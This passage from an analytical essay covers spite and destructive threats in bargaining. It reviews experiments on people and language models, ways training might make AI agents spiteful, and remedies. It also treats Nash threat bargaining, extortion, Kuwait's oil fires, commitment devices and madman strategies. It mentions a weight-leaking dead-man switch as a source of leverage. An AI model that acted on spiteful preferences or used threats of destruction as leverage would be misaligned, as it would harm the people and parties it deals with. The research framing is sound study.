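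Paying 2 pence to destroy a pound takes an *s* of only 0.02, so many of these players need not have been very spiteful. But they burned about as much when destroying a pound cost 10 pence as when it cost 2, and noticeably less only when it cost 25. Their motives also varied. Players who had received no extra money targeted the richest, and cared whether a victim had won his money or been given it. Players who had received extra money seemed to expect attacks and to retaliate in advance. In a follow-up experiment, *Fear the evil eye*, only one randomly chosen player's decision took effect, so a player whose decision counted had no attack to retaliate against. Almost half the players still burned money, destroying about 23 percent of the others' earnings.

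In *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, Abbink and Sadrieh (2008) had pairs of people repeatedly play a "joy-of-destruction" game, in which both players received money and decided at the same time how much of the other's to destroy. Players rarely destroyed any when everything was visible, but they did so in almost 40 percent of decisions when money also disappeared at random, which let them hide what they had done. Abbink and Herrmann (2009), in *The Moral Costs of Nastiness*, found something similar in a single-round game where both players started with the same amount and had to pay to destroy the other's money. People destroyed more when chance might have wiped out the other player's money anyway, although this gave them no strategic reason to. Across such experiments, people destroy something in about 30 percent of decisions. The rate is about 60 percent in vendetta games, where an attack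 can start a feud, which suggests that provocation matters a good deal.

People will also pay to reduce what others earn with the help of AI. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) had British participants count emojis in grids, some of them with access to correct answers from a language model. Another 491 people then received 40 pence each, and each penny they spent destroyed five pence of a participant's £1 bonus. On average they destroyed 36 percent of the bonus of those who had relied on the model for every task, and they destroyed more with each additional use. They also seemed to distrust participants who said they had not used the model, taking more from them than from those who demonstrably had not. A lead gained through AI may therefore attract more hostility than one gained by visible effort. But the sums were small, and the people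 destroying the bonuses did not know the participants or compete with them.

### Language models

Language models also give up points to punish, but it is hard to tell whether this is spite. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared people with four models from early 2025 or before: GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. The player saw how a stranger had divided 30 points with someone else, and could give up as many as 9 of its own 10 points to reduce the stranger's earnings to zero. All four models punished more often than people did. A 16–14 split was enough to trigger punishment, and more unequal splits made little further difference. Having to give up more points discouraged people more than it did the models, and GPT-3.5 even punished more when it had to give up more.

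Models that reason at length before answering sometimes punish less. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, ran 100 trials of each game. As a bystander who could pay to punish someone for refusing to cooperate, GPT-4o did so 98 times and the reasoning model o1 did so 59 times. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash also punished less with reasoning, but DeepSeek's models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed no consistent pattern. In the ultimatum game, the lowest offer DeepSeek-R1 would accept averaged 22 percent, against 10 percent for the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3. These averages correspond to *s* values of 0.28 and 0.11 in the formula.

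Ramamoorthy and colleagues came closer to measuring spite directly. They had eight models, including GPT-5-mini, choose among fixed payoffs for themselves and another model. In one version the options were 5 points for the chooser and 7 for the other model, 4 and 1, 2 and −2, or −1 and −6. By the formula, a chooser should take the 5 points unless its *s* is above 0.17, and pick one of the two options that give the other model a negative payoff only if its *s* is above 0.67. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick moved towards options that gave it fewer points but hurt the other model badly, while Mistral Small 3.2 remained cooperative. However, the instructions described a 100-point evaluation and told each model whether it was ahead or behind, so a model could reasonably have concluded that its task was to win.

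Other results suggest that many models do not respond to the payoffs. Bin Tareaf tested twelve open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters on a fixed series of offers from 10 to 50 points out of 100. Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 rejected nearly everything, including even splits, which would imply an *s* of more than 1. But when Bin Tareaf changed the rules so that rejecting an offer earned 40 points, only one of the twelve models set its acceptance threshold where the new rules required. Qwen3-8B accepted 10 points when rejecting the offer would have guaranteed it 40. In a separate cooperation game, reversing the order in which the two actions were listed cut Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points.

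The punishment also doesn't look much like deterrence or revenge. Bin Tareaf also had groups of four agents contribute to a common pool and let them pay to punish one another. This option raises contributions among people, but it lowered them in four of the nine models for which he could make the comparison. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports almost no correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it dealt in the next. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), inducing sadness or disgust made most of the models tested reject more unfair offers, as it does with people, but the models may have learned this from published accounts of the game.

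Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, also found that switching from open-ended to multiple-choice answers changed the behaviour of GPT-4o and three other models in about half of the study's games. GPT-5-mini, the newest model named in these experiments, came out in 2025, so there is no dependable estimate of *s* for the strongest systems now in use.

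### How training could produce spite

Macé and colleagues describe four ways training could make an AI system spiteful. The most direct is to reward it for harming others. If developers keep whichever agent scores highest in a group, an agent can succeed by lowering everyone else's score. In a two-player contest where only the margin of victory counts, the agent's goal is *x* − *y*, which is the formula with *s* = 1. Two agents that learned this goal could agree only on an even split.

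Spite can also benefit an agent by working as a commitment, because others give way to an agent they expect to accept heavy losses. An AI that learns from people may copy their habit of retaliating even when it does them no good, or infer that they value revenge. Finally, spite may come from a lesson that generalises badly. Suppose agents learn to cooperate under the threat of endless punishment for the first betrayal. If no agent betrays another during training, no agent carries out the punishment, so training does not correct its harshness.

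The proposed remedies address these causes. Developers could select agents by their own scores instead of their rank, and partly reward them for benefiting others. They could replace zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills, and remove games like chicken, in which each driver hopes the other will swerve. They could also filter vengeful behaviour out of the human examples, search for situations that provoke conflict, and penalise spiteful responses. The main difficulty is that people will sometimes want an AI to punish cheating, and developers still need good tests to distinguish that from spite.

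Macé and colleagues concentrate on preferences because agents generally try to preserve their preferences. A system without spite might be less inclined to fight destructive conflicts, even if developers failed to give it the goals they intended. For this to work, developers would have to predict how early training shapes a system's final goals, or at least count on those goals resembling what training rewarded, and Macé and colleagues are not confident of either.

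They also worry that a less spiteful AI would be easier to exploit. In the formula, cutting B's *s* from 0.25 to 0 lowers its minimum acceptable share from 20 to 0. A rival that knew this, and could make one final offer, would demand all 100 points instead of 80. Macé and colleagues expect the effect to be fairly small, because rivals may not know how spiteful an AI is, or may have committed to a strategy regardless. They add that reducing spite is most likely to matter in systems that have already failed to adopt human goals, and people lose little if those systems get worse deals. If rivals usually fail to notice an AI's spite, it wins the AI few concessions but still makes fights more likely, which strengthens the case for removing it.

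### From small stakes to states

When B is about to lose everything, even weak spite can be enough to make it prefer destruction. B has no share left to give up, so it loses only through whatever damage it suffers elsewhere, and it will prefer destruction if 100*s* is greater than that damage. If the damage is 20 points, an *s* just above 0.2 is enough, and people in the money-burning experiments paid about that much per unit of money destroyed. If the damage is 100 points, B needs an *s* above 1, which means caring more about A's losses than about its own. Nobody in those experiments faced a price close to one unit of their own money per unit destroyed. The experiments are reasonable evidence that a party facing certain defeat might leak a model or wreck a data centre out of spite, but very weak evidence that it would start a nuclear war.

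Andersen and colleagues' results also suggest that people become less willing to act out of spite as the stakes grow, and a contest for control over AI involves far more than a year's income. But their responders had to give up their own money, whereas a ruler can make other people bear the losses. A ruler who expects to survive in a bunker, or who has already lost everything he values, may behave more like a responder with only pennies at stake.

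Secrecy could also matter. Players in Abbink and Sadrieh's game rarely destroyed anything when others could see what they had done. A missile strike resembles that version of the game, while sabotage that looks like a software fault resembles the version in which players could hide their actions. The players in these experiments were also mostly strangers. Macé and colleagues think that few people want to do serious harm to others in general, but that more people want to harm outsiders, and that this wish seems to have played a large part in genocides and war crimes. Laboratory results may therefore understate the spite between countries already at war.

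A spiteful ruler needs other people to carry out the destruction, as Hitler did in 1945, whereas a player in a money-burning game can act alone.

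## How the power to destroy changes who gets what

B can gain from the power to destroy a prize without using it, and without being spiteful, frightened or desperate. If B can make failed talks worse for A, B can ask for more in a deal. Game theorists have worked out how much more, and some have looked for ways to reduce what B gains from such threats.

### From fixed to chosen threats

Nash based his 1950 solution on conditions that a reasonable agreement should meet. The two sides should not settle for one outcome if another would suit both better. If their positions are symmetrical, they should do equally well. Removing an option they would not have chosen should not change their choice, and neither should changing the units used to measure each side's satisfaction. He proved that only the rule introduced earlier, maximising the product of the two gains, meets all these conditions. He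 also assumed that both sides are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences.

The rule becomes simpler when value is transferable, meaning that each point one side gives up is worth one point to the other. Let *S* be the total value of a deal, and let *d*<sub>A</sub> and *d*<sub>B</sub> be what A and B get without one. The two gains then add up to *S* − *d*<sub>A</sub> − *d*<sub>B</sub> however the sides divide the total, and two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. Each side therefore gets its disagreement payoff plus half the surplus. For B, this comes to

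(*S* + *d*<sub>B</sub> − *d*<sub>A</sub>)/2.

Suppose a deal is worth 100 points, and that without one A gets 60 and B gets nothing. An even split of the 40-point surplus leaves B with 20 and A with 80.

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended the theory to situations where threats matter. Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, describe his model as a two-stage game. Each side first chooses what it will do if talks fail. The two sides then divide the total by Nash's 1950 rule, with those choices setting the disagreement point.

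Now suppose B can sabotage A's project, which would cut A's payoff from 60 to 0 and reduce B's by 10. B receives (100 − 10 − 0)/2 = 45, and A receives 55. B has gained 25 points from being able to sabotage the project, without doing it.

B gains from the threat because carrying it out would hurt A more than B. B's share rises by half a point for each point of harm threatened to A and falls by half a point for each point threatened to B. By this rule, even a threat that would ruin B is worth making if it would hurt A more.

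A can choose a threat too. If it could retaliate by giving up 10 points to reduce B's payoff by 30, the disagreement payoffs would be −10 for A and −40 for B, and B's share would fall to 35. Whatever one side gains from its threat, the other loses, so the choice of threats is a pure conflict even though both sides want a deal.

### Why the threat has to bind

This result depends on B being unable to back out of its threat. If talks failed, sabotage would leave B with −10 instead of 0, so B would rather not go through with it. If A knew that B could reconsider, A would ignore the threat and offer 20. B therefore needs a way to bind itself, such as the vows and automatic systems that the next section examines.

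If B prefers destruction, it doesn't need to bind itself to the sabotage, because it would carry it out willingly. By the formula for spite in the previous section, this is true if B's *s* is above 10/60, or about 0.17. With an *s* of 0.2, B would rather sabotage A than accept fewer than about 8 points. Nash's rule gives B the amount halfway between that minimum and the whole prize, which is 54 points. An unspiteful B would get only 45 by binding itself, so it has a reason to pretend to be spiteful.

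Reputation can also make a threat work. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, study two impatient players who can hurt each other until they reach an agreement. Each player has a small chance of being a stubborn type who never changes his demand. As that chance approaches zero, a rational player can secure almost exactly what Nash's threat model would give him by demanding that amount every time, accepting nothing less, and carrying out his threat while he waits. They conclude that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in such repeated games than in Nash's one-off version.

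Their model fits a strike or an export ban, where both sides suffer while the dispute lasts and can end it whenever they agree. It fits the destruction of a data centre less well, because B can do this only once and then has nothing left to offer in return for a concession.

### Deterrence and extortion

An actor can threaten harm to protect something it already has a claim to, which is deterrence, or to get something it has no claim to, which is extortion. Nash's formula does not distinguish between the two, because it contains only the total and the two disagreement payoffs. But the difference should matter to A, because A can avoid a deterrent threat by leaving B alone, whereas if it gives in to extortion, others may try the same thing.

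One test for extortion is whether A would be better off if B had no power to harm it. In the example, A gets 80 points from a B that can't sabotage and 55 from one that can, so by this test B has extorted 25 points. The test isn't enough on its own, because it would also count a homeowner's alarm as extortion, since burglars would be better off without it. Suppose 30 of the 60 points A gets without a deal are points it would seize from B. If B threatens sabotage only to keep those 30, it is deterring A, even though the threatened sabotage and the damage are the same as before.

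The test therefore needs a view about who is entitled to what. In *On the Moral Objection to Coercion*, White (2015) describes Green telling Brown, "Stay out of Malibu, or you'll be sorry." Green asks Brown only to stay away, as a deterrer would. White still thinks the threat is objectionable unless it has some special justification, and the obvious reason is that Brown has as much right to visit Malibu as anyone else.

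A state that threatens to bomb a rival's data centres unless it stops building superintelligence could be in either position. If the rival would use superintelligence to override its sovereignty, the state is defending what it already has. If the rival only wants to cure diseases and get rich, the state is more like Green. As *Demonstrating Restraint* points out, the state may have to act before it knows which is true.

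Threats to withhold cooperation can be hard to distinguish from threats to destroy. If a company's engineers threaten to resign unless they get seats on the board, their resignation might cost the company as much as sabotage would. But they would only be withdrawing future work that the company has no claim to, which looks like ordinary bargaining. It looks less ordinary if they wait until the company depends on them completely and then choose the week in which leaving would do the most damage. Someone who rejects a low offer in the ultimatum game is also withholding consent to a deal, though doing so destroys the other player's money.

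Another test is whether B would do the harm even if A could not respond. An ordinary extortionist would not, because he wants the payment and has no use for the damage. A frightened state would, because it is safer once the rival's project is destroyed. The two tests classify a spiteful B differently, because it demands points it has no claim to but would do the damage even with no prospect of getting them. Refusing its demands will not deter this B, although it might discourage others from copying it.

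### Trying to give threats less weight

*Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) proposes a "cooperative-competitive" or coco value for games with side payments. It splits each game into two parts. In the cooperative part, each player receives half the combined payoff, so both want to make it as large as possible. In the competitive part, each receives half the difference between their own payoff and the other's, so one player's gain is the other's loss. A player's coco value is the highest payoff they can get in the cooperative part plus their payoff in the competitive part when both play it as well as they can.

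Their example is a pair of hot-dog vendors who choose between a beach with 200 customers and an airport with 80. The first vendor earns $3 per customer and the second earns $1. If both go to the beach, they split the customers equally and earn $300 and $100. If the second vendor went to the airport instead, their total would rise to $680, but he would make only $80. The cooperative part gives each vendor $340, half of that total, and the competitive part moves $100 from the second to the first. The first vendor should therefore end up with $440 and the second with $240, which means the first pays the second $160 to go to the airport.

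This method is easy to compute, and an arbiter could use it, but it gives threats as much weight as Nash did. In the sabotage example, the cooperative part gives B 50 points. The competitive part subtracts 30 if B cannot sabotage A and only 5 if it can, so B again gets 20 or 45. Kalai and Kalai's longer treatment, *Cooperation in Two Person Games Revisited*, shows that all the major solutions in which players choose their threats agree when two players have full information and can make side payments. Kohlberg and Neyman's *Cooperative strategic games* (2021) derives a similar value for any number of players, which also reflects their ability to threaten one another.

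This is because Kalai and Kalai derive their value partly from the condition that a player who gains an extra option should never end up worse off. The condition seems fair when the option is a new product or skill, but it also means that nobody ever loses by acquiring a weapon.

The ROSE ("random-order surplus extraction") value, which a contributor to the forum LessWrong proposed in 2022, drops this condition. One side moves first and takes as much as it can, assuming the other will do what is best for itself. The sides then swap roles, and each side's value is the average of its two results. Without sabotage, A can take all 100 points if it moves first, because B gets nothing by refusing. If B moves first, it has to leave A 60 and keeps 40. B's average is 20, the same as under Nash's rule.

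Suppose B now gets a weapon that makes A lose 60 points whether A agrees or refuses. A has no reason to accept worse terms, so B's ROSE value stays at 20. But real threats are usually conditional. If B can arrange to sabotage A only when A refuses, B can demand all 100 points when it moves first, and its average rises to 50. The table assumes that B would lose 10 points by carrying out each threat.

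| What B can do | B's share under Nash's rule or the coco value | B's share under ROSE |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 20 |
| Cost A 60 points however A responds | 45 | 20 |
| Cost A 60 points only if A refuses | 45 | 50 |
| Cost A 260 points only if A refuses | 145 | 50 |

ROSE does not protect A from the threat in the original example. It even rewards the threat slightly more than Nash's rule does, because it ignores what B would lose by carrying it out. Its advantage is in the last row, where Nash's rule would have A hand over the whole prize and another 45 points to avoid an extreme threat. ROSE never gives B more than B could get from the prize itself, so B gains nothing by making an already sufficient threat worse. ROSE also assumes that side payments are possible and payoffs are known, and its inventor acknowledged that it was not immune to conditional threats. Both sides would have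 to accept it, which an extortionist has little reason to do.

### Refusing often enough

A can adopt a different kind of rule without B's agreement. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Eliezer Yudkowsky suggests accepting an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would have done in a fair one. Suppose you and another player would each get 12 points from a fair deal and 8 from no deal. If he demands a deal that gives him 14 and you 9, you would refuse under this rule. But you could accept one that gives him 11 and you 10, because he still ends up with a point less than if he had agreed to the fair deal.

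Refusing unfair offers at random has the same effect. Shlomi gives the example of a trade in which a fair split would earn each side $10, but the other side insists on $15 for itself and $4 for you. If you accept with a probability just below two-thirds, the other side earns slightly less than $10 on average, so it would have done better to offer the fair split.

In the sabotage example, suppose A thinks B's fair share is the 20 points B would get without a threat. B demands 45 and has bound itself to sabotage A if A refuses. If A accepts with probability *q*, B can expect 45*q* − 10(1 − *q*), which is below 20 when *q* is below about 0.545. So if A accepts 54 percent of the time, B averages slightly less than the 20 points it would have gotten without the threat.

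If this policy fails to deter B, A's average falls to about 30 points, compared with 55 if it always gave in, and B carries out the sabotage 46 percent of the time. A benefits only if B knows about the policy before deciding whether to make the threat. If B has already committed itself and A expects no further threats from anyone, A does better by giving in.

The rule also needs a definition of fairness to start from. Yudkowsky assumes that each side has one and doesn't try to supply it. *Cooperative Oracles* formalizes this by giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited, so the players can disagree about fairness and still reach a deal. Lying is harder to deal with. Shlomi warns that any method that produces efficient bargains is vulnerable to people who misrepresent what they want. For example, B could falsely claim that it would suffer terribly with only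 20 points, and a sincere B might say the same thing.

If B is sincere, the rule can cause the destruction it is meant to prevent. The B described earlier, whose minimum acceptable share is 30, would rather destroy the prize than take 20. If A treats the demand for 30 as exploitation and sometimes refuses it, B will destroy the prize whenever A refuses, and this will not discourage exploitation because B was not exploiting A. Before using the rule, A needs to know whether B chose its demand to get a larger share or cannot accept a smaller one. Making sabotage harder avoids this problem because it helps against both kinds of B.

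### Kuwait's oil wells

Iraq's burning of Kuwait's oil wells in 1991 is a useful test of the theory because Iraq carried out its threat but still lost Kuwait. Iraq invaded on 2 August 1990. Its leaders decided that month to destroy Kuwait's capacity to produce oil if a US-led coalition drove their forces out, according to the US Department of Defense's *Chronology of Events*. Iraqi soldiers wired wells in one field with explosives in the first days of the occupation, and in December they practised on six mock-up wells in Iraq.

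It is less clear how openly Iraq used this as a threat. The department describes intelligence about the preparations, not an ultimatum. *Kuwaiti Oil Fires* (2010), a blog page and so a much weaker source, refers to Iraqi threats to blow up the wells. It also reports that speakers at a climate conference in Geneva that November discussed possible effects ranging from acid rain to something like a nuclear winter. Whether or not Iraq made an open threat, the United States attacked despite knowing what Iraq was preparing to do.

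Iraq began burning Kuwait's oil wells on 16 January 1991, when the coalition's bombing started, but it set most of the fires in late February, around the start of the ground offensive. It ignited or damaged more than 750 of the country's 943 wells. It also wrecked storage tanks, operations centres and the gathering centres that collected oil from the wells. MEED, a Middle East business publication, reports that about 80 percent of Kuwait's oil production business suffered damage. ADST's *Towering Infernos* (2016), an account from an American diplomatic history project, describes how land mines around the wells slowed the firefighters. They capped the last well on 6 November.

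Iraq gained very little from burning Kuwait's oil wells. Its generals hoped that smoke would hamper air strikes and that heat and debris would slow the coalition's armies, but the coalition liberated Kuwait City four days after the ground offensive began. Iraq had also wanted higher oil prices than Kuwait did, so it had a commercial reason to keep Kuwaiti oil off the market. The threat to destroy the wells did not keep Kuwait under Iraqi control, and any commercial benefit came from carrying it out.

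The threat failed mainly because giving in would have been worse for Kuwait than the fires. While Iraq held the country, Kuwait's government got nothing from the wells. Suppose intact wells were worth 100 points to it, the coalition had a 95 percent chance of winning, and the fires would destroy 40 percent of the wells' value. War would then have been worth 57 points to Kuwait, before subtracting the other harm it would do. A threat to burn the wells could have helped Iraq bargain for part of Kuwait's oil, but it could not make handing over all of it better than war. Nash's formula assumes that B will settle for a share, but Iraq insisted on keeping the whole country, so its power to destroy was worth little.

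The countries that decided whether to fight also had less at stake in the wells than Kuwait did. They had reasons to reverse the invasion that were unrelated to the oil, and the threat did not affect those reasons. If they had paid Iraq to spare wells it had just seized, they would have rewarded extortion, whether judged by entitlement or by effect, and other governments might have noticed.

Iraq would not have gained by giving more proof that it was serious. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that a threatener can show commitment by carrying out part of a threat, and the first fires in January could have done this. But the coalition already had good evidence of Iraq's intentions, and it preferred recovering a damaged Kuwait to letting Iraq stay.

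The fires are also weaker evidence of a preference for destruction than they seem. Time magazine attributed them to spite, saying that if Saddam Hussein could not have Kuwait, he would not let anyone else benefit from it. Iraq never explained the fires, and the military and commercial motives make sense without spite. Burning the wells also did Iraq little harm once it was losing Kuwait, so it did not have to accept the heavy losses that would reveal a preference for destruction.

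Iraq avoided the problem Hitler had in 1945. Its engineers placed 30 to 40 pounds of explosive on each wellhead and connected the charges so that they could set off several wells at once. The soldiers who did it were about to leave and would not have to live among the ruins. If Taiwan ever planned to wreck its own chip plants to keep them from an invader, it would have to rely on people who expected to stay.

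## Commitments to destroy, and what happens when both sides make them

Once A has refused B's demand, B usually has no reason to carry out a threat of mutual destruction, and the more B would suffer, the less A will believe the threat. According to H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum for historians and political scientists, Schelling considered this the basic problem with nuclear threats, since a rival that could retaliate would dismiss them as bluffs. If B does not prefer destruction, it has to change its incentives, or at least A's beliefs about them, to make the threat credible.

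### Giving up the ability to back down

Schelling advises such a party to give up its freedom to retreat, and to do so where the other side can see it. He borrows the idea of the "last clear chance" from accident law, which recognises that one party to a collision may lose the ability to prevent it before the other does. A driver going too fast to stop leaves the decision to the other driver, provided the other driver notices.

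A government can commit itself by burning the bridges behind its army, or by stationing a few troops where they could not escape. Schelling also imagines someone who carries explosives that any assault would set off. This person is safer if he cannot control the explosives, because an attacker then cannot hope for him to lose his nerve.

A bet can serve the same purpose. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house, but bets a third party $5,000 that he will not pay more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, so he would walk away, and the seller does best to accept $16,000. But the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to call off the bet.

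B can instead hand the decision to someone with different incentives. An insurance company can threaten to sue more credibly than a driver can, because it has a reputation to protect in later cases. For a destructive threat, B would want an agent who is paid to carry it out and suffers none of the harm, and Hitler had no such agents in 1945.

Public vows work by making it embarrassing to back down. Union leaders sometimes convince their members that an employer could pay a wage of $2 and that only an incompetent negotiator would return with less. After that, they cannot accept $1.60 without risking their own positions. A vow needs an audience that will learn both the original demand and the final terms, so A can weaken B's vow by insisting on secret talks. A can instead offer a deal that technically keeps the vow. Schelling adds that A must then avoid treating B's concession as a surrender,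 or B will not make it.

A's best defence is to act before B commits, either by doing what B wants to prevent or by making itself unable to give in. Banks do the latter by putting time locks on their vaults, so a robber gains nothing by threatening staff who cannot open the door.

### Automatic retaliation

In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the strategist Herman Kahn took this reasoning to its limit by imagining a "doomsday machine" deep underground, linked by computer to sensors all over the United States. If the sensors detected, say, five nuclear explosions, the machine would destroy all human life. Kahn thought it would deter an attack better than ordinary weapons could, but he still considered it unacceptable because a failure would kill too many people and nobody could stop it.

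Schelling had written that no threat is too large if the other side believes it, since a threat that succeeds never has to be carried out. Kahn's objection matters because any threat may fail. Suppose ordinary weapons have a 5 percent chance of failing to deter an attack that would cause 20 points of damage. The average loss is 1 point. If a doomsday machine fails only 2 percent of the time but causes 100 points of damage when it does, the average loss is 2 points.

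The Soviet Union built a less extreme system called Perimeter, which Western writers often call "Dead Hand". It entered service in 1985, and leaders could switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and the links to the high command had failed, officers in a protected bunker could launch command rockets. These would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version but left the decision to launch the rockets to people.

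The Soviet government also kept Perimeter secret, and the Western public learned of it only in the 1990s. Secrecy would be a strange choice for a threat, because a system that Washington did not know about could not deter it. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on nuclear command systems, later explained Perimeter as a way to restrain his own side. Even if the enemy knew nothing about the system, a leader who received an unclear warning could wait, knowing that his forces could still retaliate if he died.

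Someone about to lose control of an AI model could build a much cheaper device, such as a server that publishes the model's weights unless an engineer enters a code every day. The device would give its builder leverage only if the other side knew about it and believed that the builder could not switch it off. A network failure could also set it off when nobody had made a demand.

### A reputation for madness

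B could leave its weapons under its own control and try to convince A that it would use them anyway. The strategist Daniel Ellsberg described two versions of this in a 1959 lecture. A blackmailer can seem unpredictable, so that his victim sees at least a small chance of his taking any action, or he can seem perfectly rational but indifferent to the harm war would cause. Richard Nixon later spoke of a "madman theory" and told an aide that he wanted North Vietnam to think he might do anything to end the war.

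A destruction-preferring party resembles Ellsberg's second blackmailer. McManus (2019), in *Revisiting the Madman Theory*, argues that such extreme preferences help a leader if they seem limited to the issue in dispute. If A thinks B would risk ruin over one province but is otherwise reasonable, A can settle the matter by giving up the province. But if B seems willing to risk ruin over everything, a concession only makes B stronger for the next crisis. Suppose A would get 50 points by fighting now and 70 by conceding, but only 30 if another crisis followed the concession. A should then fight if it thinks another crisis is more likely than not.

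McManus makes a similar distinction between leaders who might act on impulse. Others have some reason to give in to a leader who lashes out only when they provoke him. But giving in does not make them safer if his outbursts are unrelated to their behaviour.

McManus's example of helpful madness is Hitler's 1938 demand for the Sudetenland, the part of Czechoslovakia where many ethnic Germans lived. The British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, called Hitler "half mad", but after meeting him reported that he had seen no signs of insanity. McManus argues that British officials thought Hitler held extreme preferences about uniting Germans, and gave way partly because they believed, or hoped, that those preferences went no further. She contrasts him with Saddam Hussein, whom the George W. Bush administration considered extreme about everything. McManus acknowledges that four case studies cannot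 establish much by themselves, because other factors also affected each outcome.

The broader evidence is mostly unfavourable. *Crazy Like a Fox?* (McManus 2019), the first large statistical test, used news reports to measure leaders' reputations for madness. These reputations made leaders worse at deterring challenges in general. Once a crisis had begun, they sometimes hurt and helped only under certain conditions. McManus attributes the harm to a commitment problem, which fits her argument about concessions that fail to bring peace.

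Madness is also hard to fake. McManus cites research by Sechser and Fuhrmann, who found that Nixon, Khrushchev and North Korea's leaders failed to persuade opponents that they were mad enough to carry out nuclear threats. Talmadge and Seitz (2025), in *Why Trump's madman act doesn't work*, judge that the strategy has mostly failed. Schwartz (2023), in *Madman or Mad Genius?*, is more favourable than most. In five survey experiments, he found that seeming mad gives a leader limited advantages against foreign adversaries but has significant drawbacks at home. The historical record deserves more weight, though, because survey respondents are not governments facing a real threat. A state that wanted to use this strategy over AI would do better to seem fanatical only about its independence and otherwise predictable.

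### When both sides try to commit

B's commitment works because A is still free to give in. Schelling imagines a culture where saying "cross my heart" makes any offer final. Whoever said it first would win. But if the two sides bargained by letter, each might sign a final offer before receiving the other's, and neither could then accept the other's terms.

Suppose A and B will split 100 points evenly unless one of them commits to demanding 70. Each attempt to commit succeeds with probability *q*. If only one succeeds, the other side settles for 30, and if both succeed, neither gets any points.

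If A and B both attempt to commit, A gets 70 when only its own attempt sticks and 30 when only B's does, each with probability *q*(1 − *q*). A gets 50 when both attempts fail, which has probability (1 − *q*)², and nothing when both stick. This averages 50(1 − *q*²). If B attempts and A abstains, A gets 30 when B's attempt sticks and 50 when it fails, for an average of 50 − 20*q*. Attempting is therefore better for A when 50*q*² is less than 20*q*, that is, when *q* is below 0.4.

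| Chance that an attempt sticks (*q*) | A's average if it also attempts | A's average if it abstains | Chance of losing everything if both attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 48 | 46 | 4% |
| 0.4 | 42 | 42 | 16% |
| 0.6 | 32 | 38 | 36% |
| 0.8 | 18 | 34 | 64% |

If B abstains, A averages 50 + 20*q* by attempting, which is more than 50. So when *q* is below 0.4, both sides attempt to commit regardless of what they expect the other to do, and both end up worse off on average than if neither had. When *q* is 0.3, each averages 45.5 points, and they have a 9 percent chance of ruin.

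When *q* is above 0.4, each side wants to attempt only if the other does not. They could settle on one side committing and the other giving way, which at *q* = 0.8 would be worth 66 on average to the side that commits and 34 to the other, and would destroy nothing. But the numbers do not determine which side gets the 66. If neither can predict the other, each should attempt with probability 0.4/*q*, or half the time at *q* = 0.8. Both attempts then stick 16 percent of the time, however reliable the devices are, because each side attempts less often when the devices are more reliable. But if each side wrongly expects the other to hold back, both attempt, and at *q* = 0.8 they lose everything 64 percent of the time.

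Economists have studied similar games in which the parties also choose how much to demand. Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, describes a 2008 model by Ellingsen and Miettinen in which chance decides whether an attempt to commit sticks, and both sides end up demanding everything. The example shows why. Its threshold of 0.4 is the 20 points gained by demanding 70, divided by 50. The threshold rises to 0.8 if both sides demand 90, and to 1 if both demand 100. Someone who abstains against a demand for everything gets nothing whenever that demand sticks, so he loses nothing more by making the same demand. If both sides demand everything, they destroy the prize with probability *q*².

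In Crawford (1982), the first formal model of Schelling's idea, the bargainers themselves decide whether to back down. After they make incompatible demands, each privately learns how much he would lose by backing down, then makes his choice. In Dutta's version of the model, he would lose either nothing or more than the whole prize. If the chance of the larger loss is below one half, every equilibrium involves some risk of disagreement. As in the example, unreliable commitments are tempting because both sides' commitments seldom hold at once.

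Dutta finds much less disagreement when the penalty for backing down can take any value, rather than being all or nothing, and both sides learn the penalties almost exactly before they decide. If A demands 90, B gets only 10 by conceding, so any penalty above 10 makes B hold firm. If A demands 60, only a penalty above 40 does. A larger demand therefore makes the other side more likely to hold firm, which gives both sides a reason to ask for less. When both face the same penalty, they always reach agreement. Public vows fit this version reasonably well, because breaking one may do anything from causing embarrassment to ending a career. A doomsday machine fits the all-or-nothing version, where disagreement remains a danger.

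*Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) models parties who can try again after a clash. If they know each other well enough to abandon any plan they would both rather renegotiate, they reach agreement immediately. This is reassuring about strikes and trade disputes, but not about a clash that destroys what the parties are bargaining over.

People also demand less when they commit than a selfish person would. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had pairs of people divide €12. One person proposed a split, and if the other rejected it, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing. In one version, the responder could first commit to rejecting anything below a chosen amount. A selfish responder should have demanded €10, but most asked for about half. When both could commit, they stayed even closer to half, and almost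 no money was lost in late rounds. In the ordinary ultimatum game, without commitments, rejections still wasted money in late rounds.

Half of €12 is an obvious stopping point. Rivals for control over AI may have no equivalent, especially if one thinks its lead entitles it to more. They may also misjudge what the other would accept. Suppose B will accept no less than 35. B then destroys the prize whenever A's commitment to 70 sticks, so A averages 50(1 − *q*) by trying to commit, even if B never tries to. A will settle for 50 if it knows B's minimum, but if it mistakes B for an ordinary bargainer, it will try to commit and may lose everything.

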